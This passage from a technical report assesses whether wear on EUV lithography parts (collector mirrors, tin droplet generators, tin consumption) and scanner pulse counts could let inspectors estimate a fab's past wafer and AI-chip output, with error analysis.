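Damage inside the coating might be a better record than reflectivity, because hydrogen cleaning can't restore lost layers or remove buried tin. A laboratory could look for the tin with secondary-ion mass spectrometry, in which an ion beam digs slowly into a sample while an instrument identifies the atoms that come off. Panici and Ruzic describe a study that used this method on mirror samples capped with zirconium nitride, before and after exposure to a hydrogen plasma. The study found no erosion of the cap and no implanted hydrogen. The ion beam blurred the boundaries between layers, which would make it harder to tell how deep any tin lay.

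Tin ions with energies of a few kiloelectronvolts probably stop within the top few nanometres of the coating. At first, the amount of buried tin should rise with the number of pulses. But the same ions erode the surface, so in time they would remove buried tin as fast as they added it, and the amount would level off. The hydrogen also slows many of the ions before they reach the coating.

Counting the remaining layers would avoid the problem of levelling off until the stack was gone. The laboratory would need to know how many layers the mirror started with, and would have to cut out a sample to see them in cross-section. ASML's defences are meant to prevent this kind of loss altogether. If they work, a collector will have all its layers after either 10 Gp or 100 Gp, so the count could not distinguish the two.

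Hydrogen can also collect under the surface and raise blisters. In the laboratory study, however, a plasma that blistered samples with a silicon nitride cap left those with a zirconium nitride cap smooth. Whether a mirror blisters may therefore depend more on its cap material than on the number of pulses.

Scientists who build space telescopes have measured how similar coatings respond to known doses of ions. *Mirrors for space telescopes* (2020), a review of how such mirrors degrade, describes tests in which multilayers received between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ helium ions per square centimetre. Their reflectance dropped, apparently because the ions had mixed the layers near the top. Doses of around 10¹⁷ ions can fill a film with bubbles.

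If each pulse delivered 100,000 ions to every square centimetre of a collector, the dose would reach 10¹⁶ ions per square centimetre after 100 Gp. To calculate the number of pulses from a measured dose, an inspector would need to know the number of ions per pulse, which depends on the laser as well as the gas. Farrar and colleagues found that adding the weaker first laser pulse increased both the number of ions and their energy. A calibration for one version of the source might therefore be wrong for the next.

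Searches found no study that relates buried tin, lost layers or blisters to the pulse count of a used collector. ASML is the company most likely to have such data, since it could compare used mirrors with the pulse counters of the sources they came from.

### Collector swaps and used mirrors

Panici and Ruzic say that fabs typically replace the collector after 100 billion pulses (100 Gp) or when it has lost 40 per cent of its reflectivity. Exactly when to replace it is partly a commercial choice, because a scanner can make up for a dimmer mirror by exposing each field for longer, but it then prints fewer wafers.

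Collector swaps have become much quicker. Fomenkov gives 120 hours for the NXE:3300B, 50 for the NXE:3350B and 28 for the NXE:3400B. The NXE:3400C has a redesigned vessel with a separate door for the collector, and a swap takes less than 8 hours. Shorter swaps help output but are harder for inspectors to detect. A five-day stoppage would probably show up in a factory's electricity use or wafer deliveries, while a stoppage of one shift could pass for routine maintenance.

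A used collector is worth cleaning because a new one is expensive. Böwering and Meier list several methods, and the choice depends on how bad the contamination is. Pellets of frozen carbon dioxide can knock tin off the surface. Acid can dissolve it, but *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) notes that this usually means taking the whole collector module apart, with a turnaround of several weeks. For worse damage, a workshop can strip some of the coating's top layers or refurbish the surface more extensively.

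These methods destroy different amounts of evidence. Carbon dioxide and acid remove the surface tin but should leave most of the tin buried in the coating. Stripping the top layers removes the part of the coating where fast ions stop. A full refurbishment could put a new coating on an old mirror body, in which case the body's serial number wouldn't show the coating's age.

Böwering and Meier have also tested a way of removing thick tin splats without taking the mirror out. They sprinkled the splats with grains of grey tin, a brittle form of the metal, and cooled them to between −30 and −50 °C. The ordinary tin turned into grey tin, swelled and came loose in less than a day. They ran the tests on silicon wafers and a piece of silicon carbide, but discuss using the method in commercial light sources. If fabs adopted it, operators could clear away deposits that hydrogen does not remove.

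### How collectors fare on the six tests

Like electrodes, collectors don't stay in place long enough to record a source's whole history. A source that fired at a fifth of its full rate for ten years would produce about 3,200 gigapulses (Gp), and a collector that lasted 100 Gp could hold evidence of only 3 per cent of them. Panici and Ruzic say that work on 250 W sources has only just begun to reach the industry's target collector lifetime of 1,000 Gp. Even a collector that met the target would cover less than a third of the ten years.

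Collectors do best on the test of whether their starting state is known. In 2011 Fomenkov and colleagues had collectors measured at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, using light from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. They describe measurements at 28 distances from the centre along each of four directions. Ten collectors had very similar profiles, and the average reflectivity reached 52.1 per cent. If ASML kept a measurement like this for every mirror it supplied, an inspector would have a precise baseline, though a refurbished mirror would need a new measurement.

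The source is the only likely origin of tin on the mirror, so a thick film would contradict a claim that the source had stood idle since the last swap, as would deep erosion of an electrode. But a clean mirror would be weak evidence of idleness, because it could be newly installed, freshly cleaned or well protected.

Hydrogen removes tin from the mirror during normal running, so the record can be reversed without the operator doing anything unusual. The record can also saturate. Once a few nanometres of tin have made a spot dark, adding more doesn't lower its reflectivity further, although a laboratory could still measure the thickness.

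For ASML's machines in the table, a 10 per cent loss could correspond to anywhere from 17 to 250 Gp, a factor of about 15. Knowing the model and its settings would narrow this range considerably, but nobody has published how much the rate varies between identical sources. The two rates Fomenkov gave for the NXE:3300B in 2016 differ by a fifth, which suggests the error would be at least that large. ASML had shipped 190 EUV scanners of recent models by early 2023, according to Maas and colleagues, so it should have enough service data to work out the actual error.

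An outside inspector could measure a collector more easily than a lens, because engineers already take collectors out of the machine. While the collector is installed, the inspector would have to rely on sensors in the operator's scanner. During a swap, the inspector could photograph the deposits and send the mirror to an independent laboratory, provided nobody had cleaned it first.

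## Tin droplet generators and tin consumption

Each pulse of EUV light uses up a droplet of tin, and only a tiny part of that tin ends up on the collector. An inspector could examine the droplet generator for signs of how long it had run, or try to estimate how much tin had passed through it. Böwering and Meier list the generator's lifetime as one of the main limits on a source's uptime, so makers have tried hard to extend it.

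### From molten tin to a stream of droplets

Fomenkov's 2019 slides explain how a droplet generator works. A heated reservoir holds the tin above its melting point of about 231 °C. An inert gas forces the liquid through a filter and then out of a nozzle a few micrometres wide, forming a thin jet that vibrations break into droplets. *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by TSMC, describes a piezoelectric actuator that surrounds the narrow tube behind the nozzle and controls the droplets.

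A jet this thin naturally breaks into droplets that are too small and too close together. When ASML vibrated a 5.5 micrometre nozzle with a simple sine wave, the nozzle produced 1.7 million droplets a second, each 9 micrometres across. A more complicated vibration made the small droplets merge in flight into 50,000 larger ones a second, each 31 micrometres across and containing as much tin as about 34 of the small ones.

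Merging also leaves wide gaps between droplets, which the source needs because the plasma from one droplet pushes and deforms the droplets behind it. Fomenkov's diagram of a working source shows droplets moving at 80 metres a second, so droplets arriving 50,000 times a second are 1.6 mm apart. More powerful plasma requires larger gaps, so ASML has been raising the gas pressure to make the droplets fly faster.

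Droplets that the laser misses cross the vessel into a catcher. Tu and colleagues mention that some of these misses may be deliberate.

### Clogging, drift and an empty reservoir

Such a narrow nozzle clogs easily. Tu and colleagues warn that clogging gets worse if the generator cools below 150 °C during maintenance, and that oxygen and moisture can damage the nozzle while the reservoir is open. Oxygen also oxidises the tin, which may produce some of the particles that the filter catches.

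A generator can also fail while tin is still flowing. The first laser pulse is only about 100 micrometres wide, so a droplet that strays by a few tens of micrometres may receive only part of it. Abe, Kawasuji and colleagues report in *Key components technology update of 100W EUV light source for HVM* that Gigaphoton kept its droplets within 5 micrometres of their intended position. A particle that partly blocks the nozzle could probably deflect the jet more than the controls can correct. Even a generator with no faults has to stop when its reservoir is empty.

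Published lifetimes for droplet generators have risen about sevenfold since 2015. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, reported that ASML's early generators ran for about 100 hours and its second generation for about 200. It dates both to the third quarter of 2015, so one date is presumably wrong. It also mentions a third-generation unit at ASML that had reached about 900 hours. In October 2015, Abe and colleagues reported a lifetime of 300 hours with 20 micrometre droplets, which they credited to better control of particles. By November 2019, ASML's generators in the field averaged more than 700 hours, according to Fomenkov. This average is more useful to an inspector than the earlier 900 hours from a single unit.

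The longest recent run was 1,500 hours of continuous operation, which Ueda, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) report for a Gigaphoton source that supplies light for inspecting masks, a job with different demands from printing wafers. Figures for ASML's newer scanners are harder to find. Maas and colleagues mention thousands of hours of reliability runs on the droplet generator and other parts of the NXE:3800E source, but this is testing time, not the life of one generator. In *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput*, Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024) credit an improved generator with part of that source's increase in power, but their abstract gives no lifetime.

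A lifetime of 700 hours would be a poor measure of operating time even if an inspector knew that it applied to the generator in question, because a particle may block the nozzle on the first day or never. If failures were purely random and the average life were 700 hours, about 13 per cent of generators would fail within 100 hours, and about 14 per cent would still be running after 1,400. Real lifetimes probably vary less, since some generators stop because the tin has run out or a service is due.

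Counting many generators would give a better estimate than examining one. If failures are purely random, the relative error in the total running time is about 1/√n for n generators. If a fab had used up 100 generators with an average life of 700 hours, they would have run for a total of about 70,000 hours, give or take 10 per cent. But the inspector would need to know the average life for each design, and counting more generators would not reduce an error in that average. The count would also have to come from purchase records or from old generators that the fab had kept.

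A generator's running time is not a reliable measure of laser pulses. In 700 hours, a generator ejects up to 126 billion droplets, and the laser may have hit nearly all of them or very few. Nozzle wear has the same limitation because it depends on the flow of tin, not on whether the laser hits the droplets. The nozzle's diameter also might not change steadily in one direction, since wear would widen it and deposits would narrow it.

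### Counting pulses by weight

The amount of tin looks like a better guide, because it adds up across any number of generators. A droplet of diameter d has a mass of

m = πρd³ / 6,

where ρ is the density of liquid tin, about 7 grams per cubic centimetre. For a diameter of 30 micrometres this gives about 0.1 micrograms. At 50,000 droplets a second, the source uses about 5 milligrams a second, or 430 grams a day. A billion droplets weigh about 100 grams.

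If M is the total mass of tin supplied and h is the fraction of droplets that the laser turns into plasma, the number of EUV pulses is

N = hM / m.

A droplet's mass is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so a droplet 10 per cent wider than expected is 33 per cent heavier, and one 10 per cent narrower is 27 per cent lighter. Fomenkov's slides alone give diameters of 27, 30 and 31 micrometres in different places, which correspond to about 310, 430 and 470 grams of tin a day. Each of Gigaphoton's 20 micrometre droplets contains less than a third as much tin as a 30 micrometre droplet, so a kilogram would make about 34 billion of them, compared with 10 billion of the larger size.

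An inspector could find the average mass of a droplet without measuring its diameter by collecting the tin from an hour's running, weighing it and dividing by the number of droplets. The nozzle and the gas pressure determine how fast the tin flows, and the vibration only affects how the flow is divided into droplets. In ASML's images, 37 micrometre droplets at 30,000 a second and 31 micrometre droplets at 50,000 a second both work out at about 5.5 milligrams of tin a second, or about 20 grams an hour. The result should be accurate to within a few per cent for that generator at that pressure, but it would not establish the droplet mass in an earlier generator. A nozzle 10 per cent wider would increase both the flow and the mass of each droplet by about 21 per cent at the same pressure and droplet rate.

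### How inline refill changed the count

In older light sources, a generator's running time corresponded to a known amount of tin, set by the size of the reservoir. The patent by Tu and colleagues, for example, describes weekly maintenance. Staff turn off the laser and the generator, release the pressure and let the tin cool. They open the reservoir, insert a solid bar of tin, then close and reheat the reservoir. Cooling to room temperature and reheating take several hours. The patent proposes cooling only to 150 °C, with a fan to speed this up and robot arms to handle the hot parts.

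A generator that used 430 grams of tin a day and was refilled weekly would have to hold about 3 kg, enough for roughly 30 billion droplets. An inspector who knew the capacity and the number of refills could calculate the maximum number of droplets ejected. Each refill also interrupted production for hours, and the interruptions might appear in data from elsewhere in the fab.

On the NXE:3400C, which ASML was shipping in 2019, a spent generator no longer indicates how much tin was used. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* reports that fabs can refill the generator without powering the system down. Tu and colleagues describe one such design, in which a separate heated tank feeds molten tin into the generator as it runs, though staff still have to stop the source to refill the tank. With inline refill, a generator that ran for 700 hours would use more than 12 kg of tin, about four of the weekly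 loads, while one that failed after a day would have used only a few hundred grams.

### Where the tin goes

If the supply records are missing, an inspector would have to find the tin. Some of it is in the catcher. In the source that Tu and colleagues describe, tin vapour condenses on heated vanes around the vessel wall and drains out through holes at the bottom. Some tin leaves through the pumps as stannane. The rest stays on the walls and other surfaces until somebody cleans them.

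Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid, in *Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, estimated where the tin would go in several early source designs. For a source with 52 micrometre droplets, they assumed that the laser hit every other droplet and that half the tin in each droplet it hit could be retrieved. Of 4 kg supplied in a week, 3 kg would be retrievable and 1 kg would spread through the chamber. Only about 9 grams would produce useful light. They calculated these figures from their assumptions rather than measuring them. They were also promoting a rival design with very little tin in each droplet, so they had some reason to stress the waste in this one.

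For their weekly figure of 4 kg, they also assume that droplets flow only while the scanner exposes a wafer, for 9 seconds out of every 36. A continuous stream would use about 16 kg, and the extra 12 kg would go straight to the catcher. Modern sources use smaller droplets, but whether the droplets keep flowing between exposures matters just as much for them.

Droplets almost certainly keep flowing in the gaps between bursts of laser pulses, which are far too short to depressurise a reservoir and start again. During longer breaks an operator could stop the stream, but restarting it takes time and cooling the generator risks a clog. How long a fab leaves the tin running without wafers depends on local practice, which an inspector would have to learn from the operator.

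A source with 30 micrometre droplets that ran at a fifth of its full rate for ten years would use about 320 kg of tin if the droplet stream stopped whenever the laser did, or nearly 1.6 tonnes if the stream never stopped. An inspector who found evidence of 1.6 tonnes could not tell whether the source had fired at a fifth of its full rate or all the time.

A complete tin total sets an upper limit on production, since the laser can't make EUV light without a droplet. But an operator hiding chip production would also understate the tin. If the inspector found more tin than the operator had declared, the operator could say the extra droplets had missed the laser. Tin on the vanes would be harder to explain this way, because it gets there mainly after the laser has hit a droplet. If the fab had kept the tin drained from the vanes separate from the tin in the catcher, the weight of the drained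 tin might give a useful estimate of the number of pulses. The inspector would need to know how much of each droplet ends up on the vanes, how much leaves as stannane and how much reaches the catcher after a hit. Nobody seems to have published those shares for a modern source.

### The 1,000 W source

ASML's 1,000 W demonstration source will need a new way to convert tin to light. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026), relaying a February Reuters report, says the source can sustain this power under the conditions customers require. The source uses about 100,000 droplets a second. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* explains that three laser pulses hit each droplet, because an extra pulse thins the flattened droplet before the main pulse arrives. Jacobs, in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*, makes clear that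 reports of two pulses instead of one refer only to the shaping pulses.

Heise's *EUV Lithography* points out that the new source, with three pulses for each droplet, fires 300,000 laser shots a second. These produce only 100,000 pulses of EUV light. Current sources fire the laser twice at each droplet. An inspector reading a laser's counter would need to know which shots it included, or the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two for a current source and three for the new one.

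At 100,000 droplets a second, a source using droplets 30 micrometres wide would consume about 860 grams of tin a day. At that rate, droplets about 24 micrometres wide would need no more tin than today's source. ASML does not appear to have announced the droplet size. The table assumes 30 micrometres throughout and gives the EUV energy that leaves the source per droplet hit. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) agrees with the 250 W entry, describing pulses of about 5 millijoules every 20 microseconds.

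| Source | EUV power | Droplets per second | Light per droplet | Light per gram of tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 50,000 | 1.6 mJ | 16 kJ |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 50,000 | 5 mJ | 50 kJ |
| Current 600 W source | 600 W | 50,000 | 12 mJ | 120 kJ |
| Demonstration source | 1,000 W | 100,000 | 10 mJ | 100 kJ |

The new source would therefore need about a fifth more tin than the 600 W source for the same amount of light, if current machines use 50,000 droplets a second, as Heise reports. The current rate may be higher, because Maas and colleagues list a higher droplet rate among the changes in the NXE:3800E, and Tom's Hardware says that the new generator will "almost" double the rate. If the 600 W source uses 60,000 droplets a second, it produces 10 millijoules from each, the same as the new source, and the two would need the same amount of tin.

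Past upgrades have changed the conversion much more. A gram of tin produces about seven times as much light in a 600 W source as in an 80 W source, so an inspector estimating past production from a fab's total tin consumption would need to know which sources the fab had run and when. A single machine's source could also have been upgraded during its life. Heise reports that ASML can't yet say whether fabs will be able to fit the 1,000 W source to existing scanners, though Jacobs describes it as compatible with the present hardware architecture.

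For now it is a research milestone, and no machine on sale has the new generator. ASML expects the technology to be ready for production by 2030, when a scanner might expose 330 wafers an hour instead of 220. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, that ASML was keeping its tin plasma source. An accelerator would make EUV light without tin.

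### Generators and tin on the six tests

The droplet generator preserves even less of a source's history than the collector does. If a generator is replaced every 700 hours, the unit in place at an inspection would cover less than 1 per cent of the history of a source that had run continuously for ten years. The source is also designed to remove tin, and its modular vessel makes cleaning easier, so any tin left inside is better evidence of the time since the last cleaning than of the machine's age.

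The starting state is easy to establish for tin, because a new source contains none and each bar can be weighed before it goes in. The method is weakest on the test of a single cause, since a stream of droplets that misses the laser uses tin just as fast as one that doesn't. Tin consumption does not saturate, but a fab that melted down and reused the tin from the catcher would buy much less than its sources ejected. Richardson and colleagues thought such recycling necessary for designs that used a lot of tin.

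Calibration depends partly on geometry and is better understood than it is for electrode erosion or collector wear. It still lacks a measured value for h, the share of droplets that the laser hits, over months of ordinary production. A manufacturer could obtain one by comparing the tin supplied to a source with the source's pulse count. Weighing the tin would also be the easiest measurement for an outsider to make if the tin were still there. In practice, past consumption would have to be worked out mostly from invoices, refill logs and waste records, which makes it a form of material accounting and not a wear record. An inspector could put a sealed scale under the refill tank, but it would measure only the tin supplied after its installation.

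## From pulses to wafers and AI chips

An inspector who has a reliable pulse total for a fab's light sources, either from wear or from an unaltered counter, still has to convert the pulses into wafers. For reactor graphite, analysts use a computer model for the equivalent step, and they tested the model at Trawsfynydd. Nobody seems to have published such a conversion for scanners, but scanner makers reveal enough about speed and dose to build a rough one.

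The number of finished wafers is

W = sN / (pk).

N is the total number of pulses, s is the share of them that exposed production wafers, p is the average number of pulses per wafer pass, and k is the number of passes each finished wafer makes through this type of scanner.

The total should cover every scanner of that type in the fab. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, describes two ways to print four layers with four scanners. Each scanner can print only one layer, or all four can print the first layer and then change masks for the next. Either way, each scanner makes as many passes as there are finished wafers. If eight scanners shared the work equally, each would make half as many. An inspector who examined only one scanner would need to know how the fab had divided the work.

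### Droplets and pulses in an EUV pass

Maas and colleagues give the speed of the NXE:3600D as 160 wafers an hour, at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and with 96 fields on each wafer. A source that uses 50,000 droplets a second therefore gets through

50,000 × 3,600 ÷ 160 ≈ 1.1 million droplets per pass.

Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV. Those 20 EUV passes use about 22 million droplets per finished wafer.

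The number of EUV pulses is smaller, because the laser stops firing while the scanner moves between fields or changes wafers. The difference can be roughly estimated from two speeds that *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) lists for an older scanner, the NXE:3400B. At a dose of 20 mJ/cm², it processes 125 wafers an hour with about 200 W of EUV power and 140 with 246 W, or one wafer every 28.8 and 25.7 seconds. If the time spent moving and changing wafers is fixed and the exposure time is inversely proportional to the power, the source fires for about 13 of the 25.7 seconds at the higher power.

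A third figure from Fomenkov supports this estimate. With a pellicle, a thin film that keeps particles off the mask, the scanner processed 116 wafers an hour. The film let through a little over 83 per cent of the light on each pass, and the light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and on the way back, so about 69 per cent remained. The same calculation predicts 113 wafers an hour.

If the NXE:3600D also fires for about half the time it spends on each wafer, a pass takes about 560,000 pulses, and a finished wafer with 20 passes takes about 11 million. Doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² would double the number of pulses but increase the number of droplets by only half, because the time spent on movement stays the same.

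| Case | Wafers an hour | Droplets per pass | Droplets per finished wafer (20 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML demonstration, 30 mJ/cm² | 185 | 0.97 million | 19 million |
| NXE:3600D specification, 30 mJ/cm² | 160 | 1.1 million | 22 million |
| Same scanner at 60 mJ/cm² (estimate) | about 107 | 1.7 million | 34 million |
| Patel's working figure | 75 | 2.4 million | 48 million |

ASML reached 185 wafers an hour with a more reflective collector, and throughput falls as a collector dims. If a collector's reflectivity fell steadily by 40 per cent before the fab replaced it, its average reflectivity over its life would be 80 per cent of the original. The source would fire 25 per cent more pulses per pass than with a clean collector. ASML's specifications therefore probably understate p for a source in ordinary use.

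Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour, with the scanner available about 90 per cent of the time, is meant to reflect real production. Chen suggests an even lower speed. In March 2026 the memory maker SK hynix disclosed an order for EUV scanners worth nearly 12 trillion won, which Chen estimates at about 40 machines. If half of them added capacity for 100,000 wafers a month, with five EUV layers per wafer, each scanner would need to make only 833 passes a day. Chen infers that the scanners work at less than about 50 wafers an hour. This is weak evidence, since SK hynix may have ordered some of the machines for later expansion. Chen also acknowledges that the scanners could be faster but stand idle much of the time.

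The reason for the low speed matters to an inspector. High doses would raise the number of pulses per pass. If the droplet stream kept running while the machine waited for wafers, the wait would add droplets but no pulses.

A pulse total would also be better than an estimate from the number of scanners and their rated speed, because it already accounts for most idle time. According to the conference talk that Chen summarised in 2021, between 92 and 102 scanners exposed about 11 million wafers in one quarter. That is about 1,250 a day for each scanner, or about 40 per cent of what an NXE:3400C could expose running non-stop at its rated 135 wafers an hour. Maas and colleagues report that one scanner exposed over 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, but only 51 scanners exposed more than half a million wafers that year. An estimate from rated speed could easily be more than double the true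 figure.

### Pulses in a DUV pass

For a DUV scanner, the service interval gives a starting point. Cymer (2017) equated 30 Gp with seven or eight months of high-volume production. The best daily output of a scanner from about that time, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, was 4,600 wafers. At that rate, a scanner would make about 1.05 million passes in seven and a half months, so

p ≈ 30 × 10⁹ ÷ 1.05 × 10⁶ ≈ 29,000 pulses per pass.

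Few scanners match the record every day. If the average were 3,000 wafers a day, p would be about 44,000. Newer scanners can expose more than 6,000 a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. At that rate, p would be about 22,000 if the laser still took as long to fire 30 Gp. The 25 per cent firing share estimated earlier for these lasers comes from the same announcement, so it isn't an independent check.

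A calculation from the exposure itself gives a similar result. During a scan, the wafer moves under a narrow slit of light. Liu, Wu and Qin (2008), in *A real-time exposure dose control algorithm for DUV excimer lasers*, give the number of pulses that each point on the wafer receives as

m = fw / v,

where f is the number of pulses per second, w the width of the slit and v the speed of the wafer. To expose the whole field evenly, the wafer has to travel the length of the field, H, plus the width of the slit. The laser therefore fires

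f(H + w) / v = m(1 + H/w)

pulses for each field. If the slit is a quarter as wide as the field is long, the laser fires five pulses for every one that a given point receives.

Liu and colleagues simulated a wafer with 70 fields and 375 pulses per field, or 26,250 pulses in all. This is close to 29,000, but some of the agreement is probably luck. Their laser fired 4,000 pulses a second at 5 millijoules each, while the lasers in Cymer's announcement were probably faster and more powerful. ASML's EUV test exposed more of the wafer's edge, with 96 fields. At 26 by 33 mm each, those fields would cover 17 per cent more area than the wafer has, so some must extend past the edge. A fab that skips the outermost fields would use fewer pulses.

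### Why the ratio shifts

Dose affects the number of pulses per wafer most directly. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a dose of 10 mJ/cm² took 20 pulses at each point and 50 mJ/cm² took 100. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) explain in *ASML Dilemma* that the required dose generally rises steeply as features shrink. ASML has made its sources more powerful, but not enough to keep up, so the scanner has to slow down. A fab that moved to a finer process could fire many more pulses for the same number of wafers.

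Higher pulse energy, by contrast, can lower p. *XLA 300* (Trintchouk, Ishihara and colleagues, 2006) describes a Cymer laser that could produce 10 or 15 millijoules per pulse. At 15 millijoules, p would be a third lower than at 10, provided the scanner could move the wafer fast enough.

Variation between pulses also affects how many the scanner needs. Liu and colleagues found that the first few pulses in a burst can be up to 20 per cent too strong, because the pause before the burst lets fresh gas in between the electrodes. At constant voltage, the error in the dose was 13.7 per cent with 20 pulses at each point and still 11.9 per cent with 100. When they adjusted the voltage for each pulse based on measurements of earlier ones, the error with 20 pulses fell to 0.89 per cent. Fine features need an error below about 1 per cent, which their method could not achieve with fewer than about 20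 pulses. The scanner would therefore have to weaken the light with an attenuator and use more pulses. When Cymer launched a steadier laser in 2006, it said, without giving a figure, that better control of the dose could reduce the pulses used on each wafer. This means that a new laser or better control software could change p while output stayed the same.

An EUV source must keep some power in reserve to correct for weak pulses. Fomenkov reports that ASML cut this reserve from 50 to 10 per cent of the raw power. At the same raw energy per pulse, the usable share of the light would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, so each wafer would need 44 per cent fewer pulses.

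Field size also affects how many pulses a wafer takes. ASML's newest EUV scanners, known as high-NA, print finer detail but cover only half the usual field in one exposure. Patel, Koch and Graphein describe the smaller field as a trade-off for keeping the standard mask size. Two half fields take more pulses than one full field because the slit crosses an edge four times instead of two. If the slit's width were a quarter of the full field's length, the increase would be 20 per cent. A narrower slit would reduce it.

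The remaining adjustment is for pulses spent on test wafers, reprints and calibration. In the NXE:3600D, for example, a sensor on the wafer stage measures distortions in the optics. Trintchouk and colleagues describe a factory test of about 100 million pulses for each new laser. That is enough for about 3,500 wafer passes at 29,000 pulses each, but only 0.3 per cent of a service interval of 30 billion pulses.

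Searches found no published figure for s in a working fab. A busy commercial fab has good reason to limit test exposures and idle firing, so 80 to 95 per cent seems plausible, but this is a guess. A research line, or a fab still learning a new process, might use most of its pulses on wafers it never sells. Setting s to 1 gives an upper limit on production.

### Passes per finished wafer

The number of passes depends on the manufacturing process and can differ even between processes with similar names. TSMC's 5 nm process uses up to 14 EUV layers (AnandTech, *TSMC Roadmap Update*). The original 3 nm process uses up to 25, some of which need two exposures, known as double patterning (AnandTech, *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*). Its successor, N3E, uses fewer EUV layers and no EUV double patterning (AnandTech, *TSMC*).

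AnandTech estimates 25 layers and SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* also says about 25, but the two figures are not fully independent because AnandTech credits its own partly to SemiAnalysis. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, now uses 20, perhaps because later versions of the process have fewer layers. An inspector who knew only that a fab made "5 or 3 nm" chips would have to allow for anything from about 14 passes to more than 25.

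Double patterning doubles the number of passes for a layer, but it may not double the pulses. Patel, Koch and Graphein point out that each of the two exposures prints a less dense pattern and so needs a much lower dose. If one exposure at 60 mJ/cm² became two at 20, the layer would take an extra pass but a third fewer pulses. An inspector who counted the passes correctly but assumed the old dose for each would therefore underestimate the number of wafers.

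The DUV count is harder to estimate. Patel's 70 masks leave about 50 for DUV, but not all of these use 193 nm light. Raaijmakers describes in Bits&Chips how a wafer goes from EUV scanners to immersion scanners, which print through a film of water, and then to dry and older machines for the less critical layers. Each type has its own light source and values of p and k. A fab without EUV scanners would have very different numbers. Patel's interviewer mentions that Chinese fabs make 7 nm chips by splitting layers between several DUV exposures. If such a fab replaced 14 EUV layers with two to four DUV passes each, every finished wafer would need 28 to 56 extra DUV passes.

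### How the errors combine

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, relative errors that are independent of one another combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Trintchouk and colleagues use the same rule for the random errors of two wavelength meters. Suppose the pulse total has a standard error of 5 per cent, the number of pulses per pass 15 per cent, and the number of passes per wafer 20 per cent. These are illustrative values, and they leave out the uncertainty in s. The error in the number of finished wafers is then

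√(5² + 15² + 20²) ≈ 25 per cent.

A perfect pulse count would barely reduce this overall error, which would still round to 25 per cent. Reducing the error in the number of passes to 5 per cent would lower the overall error to about 17 per cent. A more accurate wear record therefore helps only up to a point, but current estimates from electrodes and collectors are far from that point because they could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

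If an inspector estimated 100,000 wafers with a standard error of 25 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence range would be roughly 50,000 to 150,000. A declaration of 60,000 would fall within that range even if the state had hidden 40,000 wafers. With the 5 per cent error of the Trawsfynydd test, the inspector could reject any declaration below about 90,000.

Adding more scanners helps when their errors are unrelated. If 25 scanners each had independent errors of 5 per cent in the pulse total and 15 per cent in the pulses per pass, the combined error from these two causes would fall from about 16 to about 3 per cent. But all 25 scanners would probably print the same product. If the inspector's layer count were wrong, it would be wrong for every scanner, and the 20 per cent error would remain. The result for the whole fab would be

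√(3² + 20²) ≈ 20 per cent,

and adding another hundred scanners would make almost no difference. The pulses per pass may also share an error, since scanners in one fab tend to use the same resists and receive the same software updates. In that case the total would stay close to 25 per cent.

Variation between layers is less of a problem. Some layers need a higher dose than others, but the formula uses only the average over all of a wafer's passes, so an inspector with the right average would not need the dose for each layer.

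### Telling AI chips from other chips

An EUV source that fired a fifth of the time for a year would produce about 315 billion pulses. At 560,000 pulses per wafer pass, that is enough for about 560,000 passes, or 1,540 a day, which is plausible given that the fleet averaged 1,250 a day in 2021. If each finished wafer needs 20 passes, the scanner could process about 28,000 wafers in the year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm processors. The scanner could therefore have printed the processors for about half a gigawatt, or it could have printed only other chips.

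The light pulses are the same whatever pattern is on the mask. One field can hold a large AI processor or several smaller phone chips, and both can use the same resist and dose. TSMC makes Apple's M4, a processor for tablets and computers, on N3E, a 3 nm process, and Nvidia's Rubin processors also come from a 3 nm process. Patel says chip makers have already moved capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips. A similar problem arises with plutonium and tritium in a reactor, though a fab can choose between many more products.

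Memory complicates the count further. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips, and SK hynix uses EUV to make its newest DRAM. For a gigawatt, Patel allows 170,000 DRAM wafers and 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips in addition to the 3 nm wafers, and arrives at about 2 million EUV passes. One can roughly reproduce this total with the layer counts given above:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes each | Total passes |
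|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 0.85 million |

On these figures, memory accounts for about 40 per cent of the passes. The same 2 million passes could instead make 100,000 wafers of 3 nm logic or 400,000 of DRAM. An inspector would normally know from the rest of the equipment whether a fab made logic or memory, but DRAM also goes into phones and ordinary servers.

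Even a reliable count of 3 nm wafers would not give the number of working AI chips, because some chips on every wafer will have defects. If a wafer held 60 chips, each the size of a whole exposure field, and between half and four fifths of them worked, the wafer would yield 30 to 48 working chips. IAPS notes that after fabrication the wafers usually go to a different facility, where workers cut them up, test the chips and package the good ones.

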